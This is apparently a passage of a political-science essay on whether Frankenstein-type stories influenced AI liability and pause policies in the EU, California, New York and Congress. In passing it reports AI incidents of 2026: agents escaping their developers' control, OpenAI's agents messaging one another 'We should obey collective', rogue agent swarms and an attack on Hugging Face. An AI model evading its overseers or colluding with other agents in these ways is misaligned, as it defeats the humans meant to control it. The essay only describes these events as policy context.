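Support for the pause is 6 points higher with the first version than with the second, and support for liability is 5 points lower, so the choice of fault has shifted the balance between the two policies by 11 points. That would be good evidence that the plot matters. If both versions instead raised support for both policies equally, *Frankenstein* would be serving as a general warning, and a speaker's reading of it would make little difference to which remedy people favored.

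The researcher would also have to ask readers what Victor did wrong. Many will have been told since childhood that he played God, and two pages may not change their minds. If readers of the abandonment version still answer "hubris", the experiment has tested their memory of the films. Half the participants could read a version with the names changed, to show how much the famous name adds.

Each group would need nearly 1,600 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or about four points on an evenly divided question. Four groups would need about 6,300 people, and adding the changed names would double that. This is large but possible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than the smaller version needs. The researcher should repeat the questions after two weeks and after three months, and recruit extra people at the start because some will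 drop out.

The same two stories could then go to state legislators, with links to a model liability bill and a model bill for a pause. The choice of bill would be more informative than whether a legislator opened either one. Researchers could later check public records to see who sponsored each kind of bill, although legislators who received different stories might discuss them, which would make the effect harder to measure. The main difficulty is the small number of state legislators, about 7,300. If 2 percent of them would sponsor a liability bill anyway, one version of the story would have to raise that to about 3 percent before researchers could reliably distinguish its effect from chance.

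## Which policies were adopted, and what else explains them

Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that hold AI developers responsible for what they build. Neither they nor the US Congress has banned companies from building AI above some level of capability. So if stories about creators punished for their creations influenced policy at all, they probably pushed it towards developer responsibility. But legislators also had older laws to extend, scandals to respond to and lobbyists to deal with, so they might have passed the same laws without these stories.

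The table sorts the main measures by type. Its last column covers only official texts and sponsors' announcements, so the sponsor of a measure marked "no" may still have mentioned Frankenstein in an interview.

| Date | Measure | Type | Status, December 2026 | Old story invoked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | Pause, plus liability | Nobody paused | No |
| June 2023 | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (US) | Responsibility | Blocked in Senate | No |
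| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Responsibility, plus bans on some uses | In force, some duties delayed | No |
| Sept 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Responsibility | Vetoed | No |
| Oct 2024 | Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Responsibility | Covers products sold after 9 Dec 2026 | No |
| Feb 2025 | AI Liability Directive (EU, proposed 2022) | Responsibility | Withdrawn | No |
| Sept 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Responsibility | In force | No |
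| Sept 2025 | AI LEAD Act and AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Responsibility | Not passed | No |
| Oct 2025 | AB 316 (California) | Responsibility | In force | No |
| Oct 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Pause | Not adopted | No |
| Dec 2025 | RAISE Act (New York) | Responsibility | Takes effect Jan 2027 | No |
| Mar 2026 | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | Pause, indirectly | Not passed | Musk's "demon" |
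| June 2026 | Executive order on access to new models (US) | Neither | In effect, voluntary | No |
| June 2026 | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models (US) | Neither, though close to a pause | Ended 1 July | No |
| Sept 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Pause | Not passed | No |

### Duties for developers in Europe

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024 according to the law firm Cooley, regulates most AI by its use. A company that sells high-risk software, such as a program for ranking job applicants, has to manage the software's risks, keep records and design it so that a person can oversee it, for example with the "stop" button mentioned in Article 14.

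Companies now have longer to install one. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the resulting amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Most high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

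The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as reading employees' emotions at work. The July amendments added a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Under these bans, a company may still train as powerful a model as it likes if it keeps the model away from the forbidden uses. The Act's nearest equivalent to a pause is the Commission's power to make a developer restrict or recall a general-purpose model.

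The revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive and counts software, including AI, as a product. If a cleaning robot that learns from its surroundings after the sale knocks someone down the stairs, a court deciding whether the robot was defective must now consider its ability to go on learning. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from software the manufacturer still controlled. If the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court can presume one.

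The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022 as this revision. The directive was meant for cases that product law leaves out, such as when an employer's AI unlawfully rejects a job applicant. The applicant would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, but the court could then have presumed that the fault led to the rejection. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

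### California and New York

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely, and they would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than their use.

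Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law has no shutdown requirement, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company worth hundreds of billions could easily pay. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the Frankenstein plot, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

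New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Of the state laws, California's AB 316 best matches the reading of *Frankenstein* in which Victor's fault is abandoning the creature. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A similar rule would stop Victor from arguing that the creature acted alone. But AB 316 also covers users, and a lawyer could have arrived at the rule without the novel, by considering which excuse a company would try first.

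### Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. It would have let people sue AI companies over harm from generative AI by denying those companies the legal protection that websites have. Hawley's reason was that "we can't make the same mistakes with generative AI" as with the big social-media companies (Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023)). In December he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023)).

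Two more bills followed on 29 September 2025. The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit their most advanced models for government testing before release.

By August 2026, The Center Square reported, no general AI framework had got out of committee in either chamber of Congress. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic then prompted talks between Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill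 would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could have blocked a release. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee vote could come only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Democrats have since won the Senate. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

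### Appeals for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they refused, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. No laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter described AI systems that no one, "not even their creators", could reliably control, but it named no myth. It also asked for liability for harm caused by AI.

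The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 dropped the time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and presented it on the 23rd. It has two parts:

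- a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, after which companies would need its approval before releasing a model.

The bill's definition of superintelligence matters more than its prison term. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If a court agreed with him, it could find that the ban applied to a product already on sale. The bill also bans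 systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions.

Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worries, praised them but asked for "a more measured approach".

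### The models that did go offline

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, treats the result as licensing in practice.

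Anthropic could keep building models during those weeks, so the withdrawal was not a capability pause as defined here. It was still the only measure in the table that took powerful models away from their users, and it came from a president who three months later called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He could justify it without the Frankenstein story because export controls already let the government decide which technology foreigners may have.

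### From the golem to product liability

Process tracing works best on the cases where a story was most likely to have influenced policy. For developer responsibility, that case is the Product Liability Directive, because the European Parliament had asked for new liability rules in a resolution that opened with Frankenstein's monster and the golem. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two kinds of test for a claim of influence like this. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that should exist if the claim is true, so its absence seriously weakens the claim. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false.

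The resolution did not set the reform in motion, because the Commission was already reviewing the 1985 directive. The directive obliged the Commission to report on it every five years, and the Commission had opened a public consultation on it in January 2017, a month before Parliament voted. The resolution may have made officials pay more attention to robots.

If stories of runaway creations had moved officials to change the EU's product liability law, they should have given loss of control as a reason. Their 2022 proposal was instead about software that didn't fit a definition written for objects, refurbished goods, and products sold from outside the EU with nobody inside it to sue. The resulting directive applies to accounting programs as well as robots. Recital 32 does resemble Bruno Latour's argument about Frankenstein, since it holds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to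 develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. But the 1985 directive already measured a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and most people expect a cleaning robot not to learn behaviour that injures them.

The two proposals of September 2022 are better evidence, because the rival explanations predict different results. If the stories drove the legislation, the AI Liability Directive should have had the better chance of passing, whereas if legislators were mainly repairing an old law, the revised Product Liability Directive should have. Only the Product Liability Directive passed. This is some evidence against the stories' influence, but the AI Liability Directive also interfered more with national rules on fault, which may have hurt its chances.

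The career of Axel Voss, one of the Parliament's most persistent advocates of AI liability rules, supports the same conclusion. In 2016 he cut the warning about humanity losing control of its creation from the draft resolution. He then led work on Parliament's 2020 request for an AI liability law, and in 2025, as the member responsible for the AI Liability Directive, he protested when the Commission abandoned it.

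No direct evidence has turned up either, such as a Commission memo that argued from the golem to strict liability. The lack of such a document matters less than the dates, because lawyers seldom cite novels in official texts even when novels have influenced them.

### From the demon to a moratorium

The pause side has a better candidate because one bill quotes a story of this kind. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public. Its first finding includes Musk's remark that developing AI is akin to "summoning the demon". Musk was asking for oversight when he said this in 2014, but the bill uses it to support a moratorium.

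The people who wrote the bill had certainly encountered the image, so they pass the first test, but it is doubtful that they adopted its diagnosis. The demon is half of one entry in a list of ten rich or eminent people, and six of the entries are wholly or partly about machines replacing workers. The bill also gives the net worth of five of the ten, starting with Musk's $826.6 billion. Together, these details suggest that its writers were more concerned with greed than hubris.

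Under the operative clauses, before construction could resume, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products, share the gains with workers, protect household electricity bills, let local communities refuse a data centre and ensure union jobs. Only the approval requirement, under which products must not threaten "the future of humanity" among other things, has much to do with losing control.

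The quotation is weak evidence that the image influenced Sanders's decision to propose a moratorium. A senator influenced by it would probably quote it, but so would one who just wanted an embarrassing line from Musk. Suppose a historian initially puts the chance of influence at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the quotation is twice as likely with that influence as without it, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A staff memo that argued from the demon to the moratorium might be 50 times as likely with the influence, which would raise the chance from 10 percent to about 85 percent. These numbers are invented, but such a memo would be much stronger evidence than the quotation.

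The September bill offers another test of whether the demon image guided Sanders. If it did, the image should have become more prominent, because it fits a bill on superintelligence itself far better than a bill about buildings. Neither the summary nor the announcement, Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions it. They cite that summer's escapes, the companies' own promises to stop if their safeguards failed, and the penalties for building nuclear weapons illegally. Casar added that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. The announcement even reproduces messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective", so the sponsors had real events to quote and could do without the demon.

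The old stories may also have reached both bills less directly, through the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2014 he explained the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal by citing the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Norbert Wiener had made the same argument, and Russell has often credited him. Russell signed the pause letter of 2023, as Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* points out, and the March bill quotes that letter at length. This would connect Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice to a bill in the Senate, though Congress hasn't passed either bill. The connection is weak because Russell could have reached the same view from the mathematics of optimisation and may have used the stories only to explain it.

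### Better explanations

Existing product-liability law best explains Europe's directive. It also explains, better than the European Parliament's citation of the golem, why the EU adopted a broader liability law while Congress adopted none. The EU has had a common no-fault rule for products since 1985, whereas American product liability is mostly a matter for the states and their courts. Product law explains much less about SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for the largest models, which apply to developers before anyone has been hurt.

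The sponsors of the Section 230 bill said it was a response to experience with social media. California drew on other industries. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report discussed how tobacco and oil companies had kept what they knew about their products from the public. A law that makes developers publish their safety plans follows naturally from that history. The companies were at fault, as Frankenstein was, but for hiding evidence rather than fleeing what they had made.

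AI incidents best explain when politicians acted. Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes came within months of a scandal over Musk's chatbot Grok, whose users had made such images of real women and of children. In October 2025, after the suicides of teenagers who had confided in companion chatbots, California passed a law on these chatbots that families can sue under. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal renewed their request for a vote, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representative Ted Lieu of California wanted every advanced system to have a switch that would let a person turn it off. The title of his case for it, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), resembles a monster film, but his evidence was the attack on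 Hugging Face.

Incidents don't explain all of the policies. Most of the enacted laws came before the hacks of 2026, which have so far led to letters and bills. Sanders's moratorium also came four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

Lobbying helps explain why so many measures ended up weaker than they began. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed SB 1047, and its successor lacks the parts they disliked most. But companies did not all want the same thing. IBM, itself a developer, lent some support to the developer-responsibility model by urging Congress to hold developers and users liable through the courts instead of licensing AI models, Roll Call reported. A large company with good lawyers may prefer the risk of a lawsuit years later to a regulator that can block its plans immediately.

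A more mundane cause of failure in Washington was the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. A plea to Congress published in Fortune (2026) treated this dispute as a looming threat to any agreement. On the other side, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must override state laws to do any good. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which still came closer to passing than any moratorium on AI itself.

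Competition with China is the strongest explanation for the lack of a pause. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina saw no need to slow down because China wasn't slowing down. The argument is just as common among people who want regulation. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said after his re-election in November that American AI should be the best in the world and that the government should regulate it as it does aircraft and nuclear weapons (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). People who believe the US is in a race can support safety tests and lawsuits, but they can't easily support stopping. Sanders and Casar evidently saw this problem, because their bill would require the government to seek an international ban.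 Sanders cited Ronald Reagan's arms treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can agree.

Public opinion is harder to credit with any particular law. Lawfare cites a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, but Congress hasn't created one. Public support may have made it safer for Newsom and Hochul to sign their bills, but a governor can't tell from general support for regulation whether to choose disclosure, liability or a ban.

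### Did the stories encourage caution, or help to block it?

Those who believe the stories made policy more cautious can point out that loss of control is now a legal concept. Besides SB 53's definition, recital 110 of the AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the largest models. Civil servants in 1990 would have thought either phrase was science fiction. Perhaps centuries of stories about golems and enchanted brooms made it easier for legislators to take the idea seriously when experts raised it.

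This may be true but is almost impossible to test, because every legislator in Europe and America grew up with some version of the plot. An influence that is the same everywhere can't explain why New York passed a law and Congress didn't. The documents also show a more direct source. The experts who advised Brussels on the largest models based their arguments on computing power, and California's bills set their thresholds the same way.

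The evidence is mixed for the opposite argument, that people who mocked the stories helped to defeat regulation. Marc Andreessen, who had traced the fear of AI to Prometheus and *Frankenstein*, ran a firm that lobbied against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. But Newsom's veto message agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. In Europe, the Commission announced the end of the AI Liability Directive on 11 February 2025, the day Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But the Commission must have prepared its annual programme, which contained the announcement, well before the speech, and governments had disagreed about the directive for two years.

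Republican senators who rejected the warnings of September 2026 mostly attacked the companies' motives, which they could do without calling the danger a myth. Cruz complained to Raw Story of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Florida's Rick Scott questioned the developers' sincerity, saying that anyone with a family shouldn't be building something that would kill their family.

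Mocking fictional portrayals of AI doesn't reliably predict how a legislator will vote either. In May 2023 a congressman who described himself as the only member with a graduate degree in AI wrote that films and sensational news had long portrayed the supposed dangers of AI as "evil robots with red laser eyes" (AllSides' *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, 2023). He wanted Congress to start with data privacy. The description fits Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former software developer. By the summer of 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were sponsoring the FRONTIER Act to put the most advanced AI systems under federal oversight.
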